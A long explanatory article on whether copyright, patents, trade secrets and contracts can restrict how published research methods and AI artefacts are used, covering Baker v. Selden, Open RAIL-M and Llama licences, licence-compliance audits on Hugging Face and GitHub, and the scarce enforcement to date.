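# Can contracts and licences restrict how research ideas are used?

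## What the law lets anyone restrict: expression, inventions, secrets and promises

A research method is a procedure that a skilled reader could carry out from a description, such as a way of training an AI model or a laboratory protocol. Scientists normally publish methods so that other people will use them. Sometimes the people who devised a method are happy for hospitals to use it, for example, but want to keep it out of weapons work or surveillance. A contract or licence term that forbids particular purposes is called a use restriction.

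No branch of law gives an author a general right to decide what readers do with an idea. Private parties have four narrower sources of control. Copyright covers how an author expresses something, patents cover inventions, trade secret law covers valuable information that its holder keeps secret, and contract law enforces promises. Governments have further powers over research, such as export controls, but researchers cannot invoke those themselves. Much of the litigation is American, but the basic rules apply more widely because the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* (TRIPS, 1994) sets minimum standards that every member must write into its own law.

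### The method, the paper and the artefacts

A published method usually comes in several parts that have different legal positions: the method itself, the paper whose text and figures describe it, and often artefacts released alongside the paper, such as code, a dataset, a biological sample or the weights of a trained model. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone who has them can run or modify the model. A restriction on one part does not automatically apply to the others, because people can use the parts separately. A competent reader may be able to carry out the method without any of the artefacts, and someone may run the weights without having read the paper.

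Copyright covers the text of the paper. It also covers code, since TRIPS requires members to protect computer programs as literary works. Datasets get less protection, because TRIPS covers a creative selection or arrangement of data but not the data itself.

Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that US copyright probably does not cover model weights at all. Copyright needs a human author, but an automated process sets the individual numbers, and people intervene only at a high level through the training data and the training procedure. The weights are also functional, because they amount to a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. Courts do protect compiled software, which is also a string of ones and zeros, but Henderson and Lemley distinguish it from weights because it derives from source code that a programmer wrote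 by hand. This is two scholars' prediction of how courts would rule, but if they are right, the most valuable part of an AI release may have the weakest copyright claim.

### Why copyright does not reach the method

The leading case is *Baker v. Selden* (1879), which concerned a bookkeeping system. In 1859 Charles Selden copyrighted a book called *Selden's Condensed Ledger, or Book-keeping Simplified*, which contained an introductory essay and a set of blank forms. The forms gave the same results as double-entry bookkeeping, but an unusual arrangement of columns and headings let them show a whole day's, week's or month's business on one page or two facing pages. A man named Baker sold account books that worked on a similar plan, with the columns and headings arranged differently. Selden's successor under his will sued and won in the lower court, but the US Supreme Court reversed that judgment.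 The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) reproduces the Supreme Court's decision in full in its collection of judgments.

Selden's successor had a plausible argument that using his system meant copying his book, since nobody could practise the system without ruling lines and writing headings much like those in the book. Justice Bradley, writing for the Court, rejected the argument by separating a book that describes an art from the art that people practise. The book is there to explain, he reasoned, while the art is there to be used. Copyright in a treatise on medicines gives its author no exclusive right to make the medicines, and copyright in a mathematical work cannot stop an engineer from using its methods and diagrams when a job calls for them. Where people cannot practise an art without the diagrams that teach it, the public may put those diagrams to practical use but may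 not reprint them in a rival textbook.

Bradley reasoned that a patent office examines an invention for novelty before granting an exclusive right in it, but copyright involves no such check. If an author could own a method just by describing it, he would have a monopoly that no official had examined, which Bradley called "a surprise and a fraud upon the public". Selden needed a patent to keep the system to himself. The Court did not decide whether he could have got one, but he had none, so anyone could use the system.

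Lawyers call this the idea/expression distinction, and Congress later put it into section 102(b) of the Copyright Act. The official text, in GovInfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, denies copyright to any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", whatever form the author gives it. CALI's *Limitations on Copyrightability*, a chapter in a law-school casebook, describes the section as essentially codifying *Baker*. Article 9(2) of TRIPS has a similar list and adds "mathematical concepts as such", which matters for machine learning because the main idea in a new training method may be an equation.

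The rule also limits what copyright in code protects. The House committee that reported on the Act wrote, in notes that GovInfo prints with the section, that copyright covers programs only so far as they contain the programmer's expression of ideas, as distinct from the ideas themselves. Someone who writes a training script can object under copyright if another person copies it, but not if that person learns what the script does and writes a different one to do the same thing.

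Sometimes even the description of a method gets little copyright protection. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Works Not Protected by Copyright* says that a recipe's list of ingredients with simple directions gets no copyright, although a creative account of how or why to cook the dish may. A methods section that plainly lists a training run's settings and steps in order seems similar to the basic recipe.

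### The four sources of control

Owners rarely rely on only one of these four rights, and they can combine them because each covers something different. *Who owns artificial intelligence?* (Calvin and Leung, 2020) described AI developers that used patents, trade secrets and open-source licences together. Microsoft, for example, held more US machine-learning patents than anyone else and also gave away source code.

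Copyright covers original expression that a human author has fixed in some lasting form. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Basics*, it arises automatically when the work is fixed, although the owner of an American work needs the Office's decision on registration before suing. It lasts for the author's life plus seventy years. If an employee produced the work as part of their regular duties, the employer owns the copyright, which lasts for 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, whichever is shorter. A researcher who wrote code at work may therefore have no say over its licence. Copyright binds even people who have no contract with the owner, and the appeals judge Easterbrook (1996), in *ProCD, Inc. v. Zeidenberg*, called it "a right against the world". The owner's exclusive rights cover copying, adapting, distributing, performing and displaying the work, but they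 don't include a right to control the purpose of those acts. An owner who wants to restrict purpose has to do so indirectly, by permitting copying only on certain terms. A responsible AI licence, or RAIL, does this by letting people use and share an AI artefact but forbidding listed uses. Not every term in such a licence can be enforced through copyright. Henderson and Lemley explain that US courts separate conditions, whose breach can be infringement, from covenants, whose breach is only a breach of contract.

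A patent, unlike copyright, can cover a published method itself, and it can bind people who never dealt with the owner. The inventor has to apply for it, describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to carry it out, and satisfy the patent office that the invention is new and inventive. Whether a training method qualifies at all is a difficult question. Once a process patent is granted, its owner can stop other people from using the process and from selling or importing what it directly produces. Under TRIPS, the term runs for at least twenty years from filing. Because the patent covers use, the owner can in principle permit some uses and refuse others. The main limit is geographical. Inventors must apply country by country, and Calvin and Leung point out that a patent from one country cannot support an infringement suit in another.

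Trade secret law protects information, including methods, without registration. Under TRIPS, the information must not be generally known or readily accessible among people who normally deal with that kind of information, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A group that withholds a method only because it is dangerous might have trouble showing commercial value, though a method that makes AI models more capable will usually be worth money to somebody. Protection lasts as long as the secrecy does. The holder can take legal action against a person who breaks a confidence, and against an outsider who acquires the secret knowing of the breach or who was grossly negligent in not knowing. The holder has no claim against someone who works out the same method independently.

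A contract enforces a promise, so the person who asks for the promise need not own anything. In *ProCD*, the company had spent more than $10 million compiling a database from over 3,000 telephone directories, and it sold a consumer edition for about $150 under a licence that allowed only non-commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and resold the listings online. Judge Easterbrook assumed that nobody held copyright in the database but still enforced the licence, because the software had displayed the terms and would not run until the user accepted them. How long such a promise lasts depends on what the parties agreed. A contract generally binds only those who agreed to it, a rule called privity, so Easterbrook wrote that the licence would not affect someone who found the discs on the street. American courts disagree about when federal copyright law preempts, or displaces, a contractual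 claim of this kind.

### What publication changes

Unless it is seeking a patent, a research group has the most control over a method before publishing it, when it can choose whom to tell and ask each person to agree to restrictions.

Publication ends the secrecy of whatever the paper discloses. Under the TRIPS test, information that specialists can readily get is not secret, even if few of them have read the paper yet. Details left out of the paper can remain secret. For example, a group might publish the outline of a training method and withhold the data mixture that makes it work well. But a paper that omits enough to preserve real control will be hard for other scientists to reproduce.

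An invention must be new to be patented, so publishing a paper about it before applying for a patent can prevent the inventor from getting one, in some countries immediately. Publishing after applying does not have this effect. Patenting is an alternative to secrecy because it requires the inventor to disclose the invention. An inventor who publishes and never applies has, in the words of *Baker*, "given to the public" the art that the paper describes.

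Readers have promised nothing, but the group might try to bind them by printing a notice on the first page that anyone who reads on agrees to use the method only for peaceful ends. According to Henderson and Lemley, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, enforces online terms that a user has to click to accept, but not terms merely posted somewhere on a website. A notice in a PDF looks much more like the posted terms. Putting the paper behind a click-through page would bind the people who clicked, but not a student who heard the method from one of them in a seminar.

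None of this weakens the copyright in the text. But copyright does little for a group worried about how people use the method, since people can misuse the method without reprinting the paper.

### One method and four recipients

Suppose a research group develops a training method that makes language models safer by making them much harder to talk into helping with an attack. The method also produces more capable models with the same computing power, so a developer with no interest in safety could use it just to build a stronger model. The group publishes a paper and releases its code and the weights of one trained model under a licence that permits safety work and forbids using the release to increase capability. The group is interested in four recipients.

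The first is a user who downloads the code and weights from the group's own page and clicks to accept the licence. This user has made a promise and also needs the group's permission to copy the code.

A stranger who reads the paper but downloads nothing has agreed to no terms and copied no code. Under *Baker*, the group's copyright in the paper does not prevent anyone from using the methods it describes.

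A colleague at another university learned of the method months before publication, after agreeing to keep it confidential. While the method was secret, the group could restrict this colleague in a way it could never restrict the stranger. Now that the paper is out, whether it still can depends largely on the wording of the agreement and on what the group left out of the paper.

The last case is a foreign firm in a country where the group has no patent. The firm has never dealt with the group. It downloads the paper from the internet and the weights from a site where somebody has re-uploaded them without the licence, which Henderson and Lemley report happens regularly. If the firm also copies the code, the group may have a copyright claim, but the U.S. Copyright Office warns authors that no international copyright exists, and the claim would depend on the law of the country where the firm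 copied the code.

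## How use-restricted AI licences work and what they cover

Use-restricted licences like the one in that example exist, and a volunteer group called the RAIL Initiative has promoted them since 2019. According to the group's *From RAIL to Open RAIL*, a RAIL must both forbid certain uses and require anyone who passes on the artefact, or something derived from it, to impose at least the same restrictions.

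The group's early licences, starting with the Responsible AI Source Code License (2019), covered source code and finished software, and later ones covered model weights. In 2022 the Initiative helped write a licence for BLOOM, a large language model built by an open research collaboration called BigScience. BigScience (2022) then turned it into a general template, the Open RAIL-M License, that any developer could attach to a model. Other projects adapted the template. The RAIL Initiative notes that the version for the image generator Stable Diffusion leaves out two of the original restrictions. One required users to disclose that content was machine-generated, and the other prohibited impersonating people without their consent, for example through deepfakes. Those two seem the most relevant to a program that makes realistic pictures.

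### The terms of Open RAIL-M

Under Open RAIL-M, each contributor gives the user a free, worldwide, perpetual and irrevocable copyright licence to copy, display, sublicense and distribute the model, its derivatives and the accompanying code. A separate clause grants patent rights. The licence allows commercial use but does not cover the training data.

An attachment lists thirteen forbidden uses. Users may not use the model to break any applicable law, exploit minors, harass people, or spread verifiably false information to harm someone. They also may not use it for fully automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights, for medical advice, or to generate information for law enforcement or asylum processes. BigScience claims no rights to the outputs users generate, but users may not put those outputs to a forbidden use either.

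The list does not mention weapons or military work, and nothing in it would stop a developer from using a safety method to build a more capable model. A research group worried about either use would have to write its own clause, and the RAIL Initiative advises licensors to consult a lawyer before changing the restrictions. Some licensors have changed them, including the chip company AMD. Its *Micro-World Open RAIL-MSD* licence, which covers a model with its code and data, replaces the standard list with AMD's own policy, which bans weapons and military applications.

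Anyone who redistributes the model must include the restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in their own agreement with recipients, tell recipients about the restrictions and give them a copy of the licence. Offering the model as a hosted online service counts as distribution. Redistributors may otherwise choose their own terms for modified versions.

The lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, found this duty oddly incomplete because the licence does not specify who can enforce it. Suppose BigScience releases a model, another company improves it, and somebody uses the improved version to harass a stranger online. Mitchell could not tell whether the victim or BigScience could sue, or whether the company that improved the model would have to. The licence also obliges developers to "require" their users "to comply" with the restrictions. Mitchell would have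 preferred "agree", which signals to lawyers that a contract exists. Mitchell thought a stronger licence would let people harmed by a misuse enforce the terms themselves and make developers report suspected violations up the licensing chain.

Open RAIL-M reaches furthest in its definition of a derivative. Under copyright law, a derivative work must take protected expression from the original. BigScience's definition covers ordinary modifications, such as fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), but also any other model made by transferring "patterns of the weights, parameters, activations or output" so that it performs similarly. It explicitly includes distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another to give it similar abilities. A developer might send the licensed model a million prompts, save the answers, and train a new model on them from scratch. The new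 model would contain none of the original weights, but all thirteen bans would still apply to it.

These restrictions would apply through contract, though, and probably not through copyright. Henderson and Lemley think that model outputs, like weights, are largely uncopyrightable. So the distillation clause may bind a developer who accepted the licence, but not a stranger who finds the million answers posted online and trains a model on them.

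Open RAIL-M has no general termination clause. It ends the patent licence if the user files certain patent suits, but it does not cancel the copyright licence if the user breaks the licence's use restrictions. A licensor could still argue that a grant made "subject to the terms and conditions" never covered the forbidden use. BigScience also reserved the right to restrict misuse remotely and asked users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. It is hard to see how remote restriction would work for a file on somebody else's computer. The Micro-World licence drops the words "perpetual" and "irrevocable" from the copyright grant and lets AMD terminate for any breach, after which the user must delete the artefact.

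### Versions for code, data and applications

The RAIL Initiative names its licences by what they restrict: D for data, A for applications, M for models and S for source code. A RAIL-MS, for example, restricts the use of both the model and the code. The prefix "Open" means the artefact is free of charge and recipients may relicense it as they like if they keep the restrictions. Developers can also limit an artefact to research. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) describes an online generator where developers choose a research-only, proprietary or open licence, then pick the artefact.

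The letters matter because a model licence can leave the code unrestricted. BigScience exempted its code from the use bans, and BLOOM's code was already available on ordinary open-source terms. BigCode's *CodeML Open RAIL-M v0.1 License*, for another family of models, does not license the accompanying code. A user forbidden to run BLOOM for the police could still use BLOOM's training scripts to train a policing model from scratch.

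The Responsible AI Source Code License, version 1.1 (2022), is meant to close that gap. Its bans are arranged by sector. Users may not use the code to infer people's religion or sexual orientation, set insurance premiums, predict who will commit a crime, or make realistic fake video of people without labelling it. On paper, the licensor has strong remedies. After a forbidden use, it may end the licence, switch the software off through instructions built into it, demand that the user destroy all copies, and post a notice of the violation on its website for a year. The wording prescribed for this notice says the licence "was violated by the Licensor", presumably a drafting error for the licensee. The RAIL Initiative recommends putting a reference to the licence in every file and preferably in every function, which would help keep the terms attached when people copy fragments of the code.

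The source-code licence defines "derivative works" as US copyright law does, so it covers less than Open RAIL-M. Its bans apply to copied and adapted code, but it is much less clear whether they apply to a model that somebody trained by running the code. Training a crime-prediction model is arguably a use of the code to predict crime, but a court could equally find that the trained model, not the code, makes the predictions. A group that wants to restrict the use of both its code and its trained models should therefore license each of them.

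Data licences can also extend to models trained on the data. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) counts a model trained on any of its data as a derivative of that data. In *The Case for Contextual Copyleft*, Shanklin, Hine and colleagues propose similarly extending open-source duties from code to the models trained on it.

Some of these licences are meant for researchers. The RAIL Initiative's *AI Pubs RAIL Licenses* are for authors to use with the "assets related to their AI papers", meaning code and models. In *RAIL License* (2023), the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, offered them to authors whose papers it had accepted, also for code and models. Neither offer covers the method in the paper.

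### Meta's licence for Llama

Meta wrote its own licence for its Llama models, which mixes ethical restrictions with commercial ones. The licence incorporates a separate acceptable use policy that lists the forbidden uses. The 2023 policy for Llama 2 banned many of the same uses as the RAIL lists, as well as military and warfare uses. Henderson and Lemley report that when a US government agency asked in 2024 about the risks of openly available models, Meta pointed to the policy, saying that it "prohibits specific high risk use cases".

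The Llama 2 licence also required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission, and it prohibited everyone from using Llama's outputs to improve a rival language model. BigScience would have allowed such training if the use bans carried over. Meta relaxed the rule with Llama 3.1 in 2024, letting developers train other models on the outputs if they distribute them under names that start with "Llama". Like AMD, Meta can terminate the licence for breach and require deletion. Henderson and Lemley expect courts to be even less willing to enforce terms against competition than terms about responsible use, so Meta's limits on competitors may be harder to enforce than its use bans.

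### When a breach infringes copyright

If someone breaks a licence's terms, the licensor might sue for breach of contract, copyright infringement, or both. Infringement is the better claim because it can also be brought against people who aren't party to the contract, and courts more readily order an infringer to stop. But an infringement claim requires the licensor to have a copyright in the artefact, and the broken term must be one that copyright can enforce.

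Licences for weights have a weaker legal basis than licences for code, because the doubts about human authorship and functionality from the previous section apply directly to weights. A developer could reply that people chose the data and designed the training, but would still have to show that those choices count as authorship of the resulting numbers. The drafters of these licences seem to have known about this problem. BigScience's definition of a licensor includes people who "may have rights in the Model", and AMD's licence has copyright and patent grants that "may apply". If the weights have no copyright, nobody needs permission to copy them. The licence could still work as a contract, although Henderson and Lemley think federal copyright law may displace some contract claims. They compare the situation to a dictionary publisher trying to control how readers use a word they learned from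 the dictionary.

If a court did find copyright in the weights, it would then have to decide whether the broken term was a condition of the permission or a covenant, meaning a separate promise. Two American appeals court decisions show the difference.

*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) concerned an open-source project, managed by Robert Jacobsen, that made software for model railways. A competitor copied some of the project's files into a commercial product and left out the credits and notices of changes that the licence required. The licence allowed copying "provided that" users met those requirements. The Federal Circuit read this wording as a condition, so copying without the notices could be copyright infringement even though the software was free.

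*MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) concerned Glider, a program that played the online game *World of Warcraft* automatically while the player was away. Blizzard's terms of use banned such bots. The Ninth Circuit treated the ban as a covenant. Players who ran Glider broke a promise, but they did not infringe copyright, because using a bot does not violate any of Blizzard's exclusive rights, such as copying or distributing the game. The court worried that if wording alone could create a condition, a software company could turn any behaviour it disliked into copyright infringement.

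The two decisions apply differently to two parts of Open RAIL-M. Its redistribution clause allows sharing copies "provided that You meet the following conditions", which is very close to the language in *Jacobsen*, and distribution is one of copyright's exclusive rights. Someone who re-uploads the weights without the use restrictions could therefore be an infringer, if the weights are copyrightable. The list of forbidden uses, however, begins "You agree not to use", which looks like a promise. AMD's drafters tried to fix this by making the whole grant "conditioned upon compliance" with the restrictions. That wording is better, but it doesn't overcome *MDY*, since running a model to give medical advice looks a lot like running a game with a bot. Blizzard lost on this point even though players copied *World of Warcraft* into their computers' memory, so a licensor may not succeed by arguing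 that running a model also copies it into memory.

So the restrictions on what a model may be used for, which are the reason for having such a licence, are probably enforceable only as contract terms. Damages for breach of contract normally compensate the licensor for a loss, and a researcher who gave the weights away would have trouble proving one. Mitchell observes that a successful suit might win little more than a promise to stop, backed by a court order, and no money. These predictions come from general copyright cases because, as The Turing Way's *‘Ethical Source’* notes, courts have yet to rule on enforcing RAIL licences.

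### The case for the licences

Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2022), several of whom belong to the RAIL Initiative, make the fullest argument for use-restricted licences in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*. Conferences and journals increasingly expect authors to release code and models with their papers. An author who fears misuse can withhold them, which makes the work harder to check, or release them and lose control over how they are used. Ethical guidelines are not binding and legislation is slow, whereas authors can write a licence themselves and use it today.

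Contractor and colleagues also show that licence terms can address a model's specific technical weaknesses. They took published fact sheets for five IBM models and wrote terms based on the known weaknesses. For a weather model trained on data from the northeastern United States, they wrote a ban on forecasting anywhere else. For an image-captioning model that always produces a caption, even for objects that were not in its training data, they banned use in guiding visually impaired people. Developers are likely to know these limits better than any regulator, and users who follow the terms avoid a real hazard.

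Contractor and colleagues' argument about compliance relies on company lawyers as well as courts. At large companies, lawyers review the licence of every piece of software before engineers may use it, and they will tend to avoid a restricted use because litigation is expensive. Contractor and colleagues think the leverage is greatest for models that are expensive to recreate, and cite a reported training cost of more than $10 million for GPT-3. Licences therefore give more leverage over weights, and much less over a training method that a reader can apply to a model of any size.

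They acknowledge that an independent developer can hardly afford to sue a large corporation, and suggest that communities might list violations publicly and find lawyers who will work for free. They also concede that cutting off a user is far easier when the model runs on the developer's own servers, which is an argument for not releasing the weights.

### Objections to the licences

Vague terms are one problem. Contractor and colleagues cite the licence for JSON, a common data format, which requires people to use the software "for Good, not Evil". Most users can persuade themselves that they comply. The RAIL lists are more definite, but some of their clear bans are too broad. Open RAIL-M prohibits providing "medical advice and medical results interpretation" with no exception for doctors, so a hospital using the model to help read test results would be in breach. AMD's version bans only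 advice intended to replace a professional's. Banning harmful uses without also banning good ones takes more detail, which makes a licence longer, and Contractor and colleagues acknowledge that complicated licences are harder to enforce.

Open-source organisations object to use-restricted licences because the Open Source Definition forbids discrimination against any field of endeavour. The dispute is partly about who may use the word "open", but it also affects how researchers can license their code. Version 3 of the GNU General Public License, or GPL, requires developers to pass on every freedom they received, so nobody can add use restrictions to code that came under it. A researcher whose training script builds on GPL code may have no right to release the script under a RAIL. Code under more permissive licences, such as Apache 2.0, does not cause this problem.

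In April 2026 the Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, called the RAIL licences nonfree and unethical, according to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*. It complained that they do not require developers to share the training inputs, settings and source code that would let users control their own computing. It also argued that denying people a program stops them from using it for the common good. The first complaint is correct but not very relevant to a group concerned with misuse, because publishing the full training recipe would also help people misuse it.

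The objection most relevant to safety is that bad actors ignore licences. An Open Source Initiative post on the emerging landscape of open AI cites John Weitzmann of Wikimedia as arguing that use restrictions are ineffective. Mitchell answers that a credible legal threat does deter some people, at least those who read the terms and whom a court could reach. That seems right for a hospital system or a listed company, which has assets and a reputation to lose, but an anonymous harasser or a foreign army has little to fear from a licence. Licences may therefore help a good deal against careless use by respectable firms, but deliberate misuse calls for other measures.

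### A "viral" licence for safety

In *A Viral License for AI Safety*, Vendrov and Kozak proposed a licence, modelled on the GPL, that would shape how companies develop AI as well as rule out harmful applications. Anyone who distributes a program containing GPL code must release the whole program under the GPL, so the duty passes on with each copy. AI research also builds on earlier code and pre-trained models. If most of that material carried a licence requiring safety practices, they reasoned, the first artificial general intelligence would be more likely to come from developers who followed those practices.

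Their post suggests licence clauses but leaves the drafting to lawyers. Developers who build on the code might have to undergo an outside safety audit, show a new model to an external reviewer before release, or follow listed practices such as red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its faults. A company that became extremely successful might owe part of its earnings to the public. Another clause would require developers to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to general AI and start helping it, as OpenAI promises to do in its charter. Because many safety measures have yet to be invented, a version clause could apply later licence terms to code that had already been released. A committee of respected researchers could decide whether someone had broken the licence.

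Judges have made large companies comply with the GPL, which Vendrov and Kozak found encouraging. But the GPL's central duty applies when people distribute copies, which copyright already controls. A duty to share profits or stop competing has no such connection to copyright, and under *MDY* it would probably be only a contractual promise. The GPL also lets a company modify code and run it privately. An AI laboratory can train a dangerous model and use it internally without distributing it, so a safety licence would need to restrict private use too. Violations would then be harder to detect, and the copyright claim would be harder to make.

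A more basic objection, from a commenter on the post, was that large companies avoid GPL software and write their own closed versions, and have the engineers to do the same with AI code. One reply was that the GPL threatens a company's whole proprietary business, while most of the proposed safety clauses would burden it little. That distinction is fair for an advance-warning rule or a list of good practices, but less convincing for the version clause, under which a company accepts terms that somebody else will write later. Another commenter doubted that anyone could turn broad principles into rules clear enough for a company's lawyer to apply.

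### The reader who rebuilds the method

The safety group released its model's weights under Open RAIL-M. Because of how the licence defines what it covers, a company could avoid it by reading the group's paper, writing new code, collecting new data and training a model from random starting weights.

That licence defines the "Model" as the accompanying weights and parameters. This developer has a different set, so the new model is not a modification of the group's model. It might behave in much the same way, but that alone would not make it a derivative, because the definition requires a transfer of patterns from the licensed model's weights, activations or outputs, and the developer has taken only the description of a procedure.

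The group might argue that its paper is "Complementary Material" because that term includes accompanying documentation. Even if a court agreed, the thirteen bans apply only to the model and its derivatives. A source-code licence would not help the group either, because it uses the copyright definition of a derivative work. Under *Baker* and section 102(b), new code does not infringe merely by carrying out the same method.

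The new model would, however, fall within the definition if the developer started from the released weights, or trained it on examples generated by the released model so that it performs similarly. Opening the group's source code also matters because the RAIL source-code licence treats anyone who accesses the software as having accepted its terms, but the restrictions would still cover only that code and works derived from it.

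The group could write a broader licence that defined a derivative as any model trained with its method. Someone who wanted the weights badly enough might agree to that term, which could then bind them as a contract. The developer who worked from the paper never needed the weights, so they have no reason to accept the licence.

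## Whether users obey these licences and whether anyone enforces them

By the end of 2023, developers had attached use-restricted licences to about 40,000 AI projects. Most were models on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models, where uploaders can label their models with a licence. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) reports that 209 models there were under a Responsible AI License (RAIL) in September 2022 and 41,700 in January 2024. By then RAILs covered 24% of the models that had any licence, second only to Apache 2.0. Another 3,566 models used Meta's Llama 2 licence.

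A few famous releases account for much of that growth. Image generators were the most common kind of model under these licences, largely because of Stable Diffusion, whose licence requires anyone who modifies the model to pass on the restrictions. Many uploaders may therefore have inherited a RAIL without much thought. RAILs ranked only fourth by downloads, behind Apache, MIT (another permissive licence) and Creative Commons.

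The share of licensed models with use restrictions has since halved, although the number of restricted models has grown. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, found use restrictions on 12.1% of roughly 650,000 licensed models in May 2025, or about 79,000 models, while 61.5% had ordinary open-source licences. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, looked only at the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026. Of these, 61.4% had permissive licences and 17.8% had custom licences with use restrictions.

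To learn why developers choose these licences, the 2024 team interviewed four people who had released well-known language, code, vision or robotics projects under one. They wanted to share their work but worried about how people would use it, and ordinary open-source licences gave them no way to restrict that use. A roboticist wanted terms covering harm to both people and property, since robots can cause either. Drafting was an obstacle, and one interviewee described licensing as "not our expertise". The reasons they gave are plausible, but four prominent adopters cannot represent everyone behind the 41,700 uploads, and some of the researchers had helped to design the licences.

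In the online licence generator's first 14 months, people used it to make 308 licences, nearly half of which covered source code. They most often chose clauses against deception, law-breaking and malware, and seldom chose those about warfare, injury or death. McDuff and colleagues suggest that people found it hard to imagine a text-generating model causing such harms.

### Licence terms that disappear downstream

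Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, examined what happens to a model's licence when programmers build the model into an application. They collected licence labels for 1.6 million models, then took the 9,112 with more than 20 likes and searched for their names in Python files on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They analysed each file's structure to confirm that the program ran the model and did not just mention it in a comment. This left 6,999 models used in about 136,000 code repositories, and the team compared each model's licence with the licences of the repositories that used it.

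The model's licence conflicted with the repository's in 35.5% of 362,424 model-to-repository links. In 85% of those conflicts, the model had an AI-specific licence and the repository had a permissive one. Only 0.4% of links from models with AI-specific licences led to a repository with the same kind of licence, compared with 25.3% for copyleft licences such as the GPL.

The 35.5% figure depends heavily on the assumption that an application must include the original terms of any AI-specific licence on a model it uses. When Jewitt and colleagues instead applied the European Commission's licence-compatibility table, which does not account for such terms, they found conflicts in only 3.2% of links. Their own rule is closer to what the licences require of people who redistribute a model. But a Python program often contains only the model's name and not its weights, which download from Hugging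 Face when somebody runs the program. The programmer could reasonably put a permissive licence on code they wrote themselves, and the user would still get the weights from a page that displays the original licence, so some of these conflicts are probably not breaches.

Dropping the terms from a modified model is harder to excuse, because that model contains the licensed weights in altered form. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and linked modified models to the ones their developers had started from. The licence label changed in about 15% of the 320,065 links, mostly from restrictive licences to permissive or copyleft ones. Models derived from Google's Gemma, for example, most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, although Gemma's licence required developers to give recipients a copy of its terms.

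Laufer and colleagues infer that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal enforcement. That may be right, but a label is weak evidence of whether any single model complies with its licence. Since Open RAIL-M allows other terms for modified versions, a model labelled Apache might still have the use restrictions in an attached file. The 85% of labels that stayed the same don't prove compliance with RAILs either, since many were permissive to begin with.

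Carelessness may explain much of the loss of RAIL terms. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, audited models and datasets with permissive licences, which don't restrict use and require little more than including the licence text and keeping the copyright notice. They found that 95.8% of the models and 96.5% of the datasets lacked the full text. Where a model did have both the text and a notice, only 5.75% of the applications using it preserved the notice. If developers rarely pass on a short notice that is easy to keep and doesn't restrict use, the disappearance of RAIL terms does not show that they object to the terms or plan to break them.

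Passing on models without their restrictions weakens the licences. A recipient may never learn that the restrictions exist, and has a good argument that they never agreed to them.

### Evidence of forbidden uses

All of these audits measured lost notices and mismatched licences, which don't show how a model is used. For example, a company can keep the full licence text and still use the model for surveillance.

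Arshid, Bifolco and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning in the Wild*, came closer to measuring forbidden uses. They began with 12,523 Python projects in areas related to those the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk, including healthcare, finance and autonomous driving, and narrowed them to 173 that used a popular library for running models. Reading the code by hand, they found 45 projects in which a model's output drove decisions, including 36 in which the decision was fully automated. One project sent a vehicle's sensor data to a model and applied the throttle and brakes based on the model's output.

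They then compared the 45 projects with the terms of use for each model and found potential violations in 25. Fourteen of these projects used OpenAI's GPT models, whose terms forbid automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. Six used Llama, whose policy bans the unlicensed practice of medicine, law or finance.

These are only potential violations, because the researchers read public code, which does not show whether a hospital or bank ever ran it, and they included 20 projects that only make recommendations. Some of the terms may also not have bound the developers. Four of the projects used Alibaba's Qwen models, but Chae and colleagues found that Qwen's usage policy does not appear in the documentation published with the models, most of which are under Apache 2.0. A developer could have downloaded Qwen, read everything on the page, and reasonably concluded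 that no use restrictions applied. The study is good evidence that people build things that these terms appear to forbid, but 25 out of 45 is not an estimate of how often users in general break them.

### What enforcement there has been

As of December 2026, no court is known to have ruled on a use restriction in a RAIL. In 2025 Henderson and Lemley found that no AI developer had sued for money or an injunction over its terms of use, and that enforcement was limited to suspending some accounts.

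Developers have had opportunities to enforce their licences. People have adapted open image generators such as Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real people without their consent, which almost all the licences prohibit, but the developers did not sue them. The San Francisco City Attorney sued website operators over such images in 2024, but under California's business law, which lets a public authority sue without owning the model or having a contract with anyone.

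Henderson and Lemley doubt that cost explains the developers' restraint, since some of them are among the largest companies in the world. They think weak legal claims and a conflict of interest explain it better. AI companies collect training data from websites whose terms may forbid it, so a company that persuaded a court to enforce its own terms strictly would help those websites sue it. A university group that had not collected data this way would be a more sympathetic plaintiff, though it would have much less money for lawyers.

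The nearest pending test found in late 2025 was a federal lawsuit over data, described in Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025). The legal publisher Fastcase accuses Alexi, an AI company, of using licensed data for generative AI in breach of their agreement. The outcome may depend on how the court interprets words such as "training" and "internal research" in the agreement. In December 2025 the court refused Alexi's request for emergency relief because the harm Alexi feared from losing access to updated data was too speculative, but it did not decide what the licence allows. Even a clear win for Fastcase would be a poor guide to whether courts would enforce a RAIL, because the two companies had a direct agreement, whereas many people who use an open model have never dealt with its developer.

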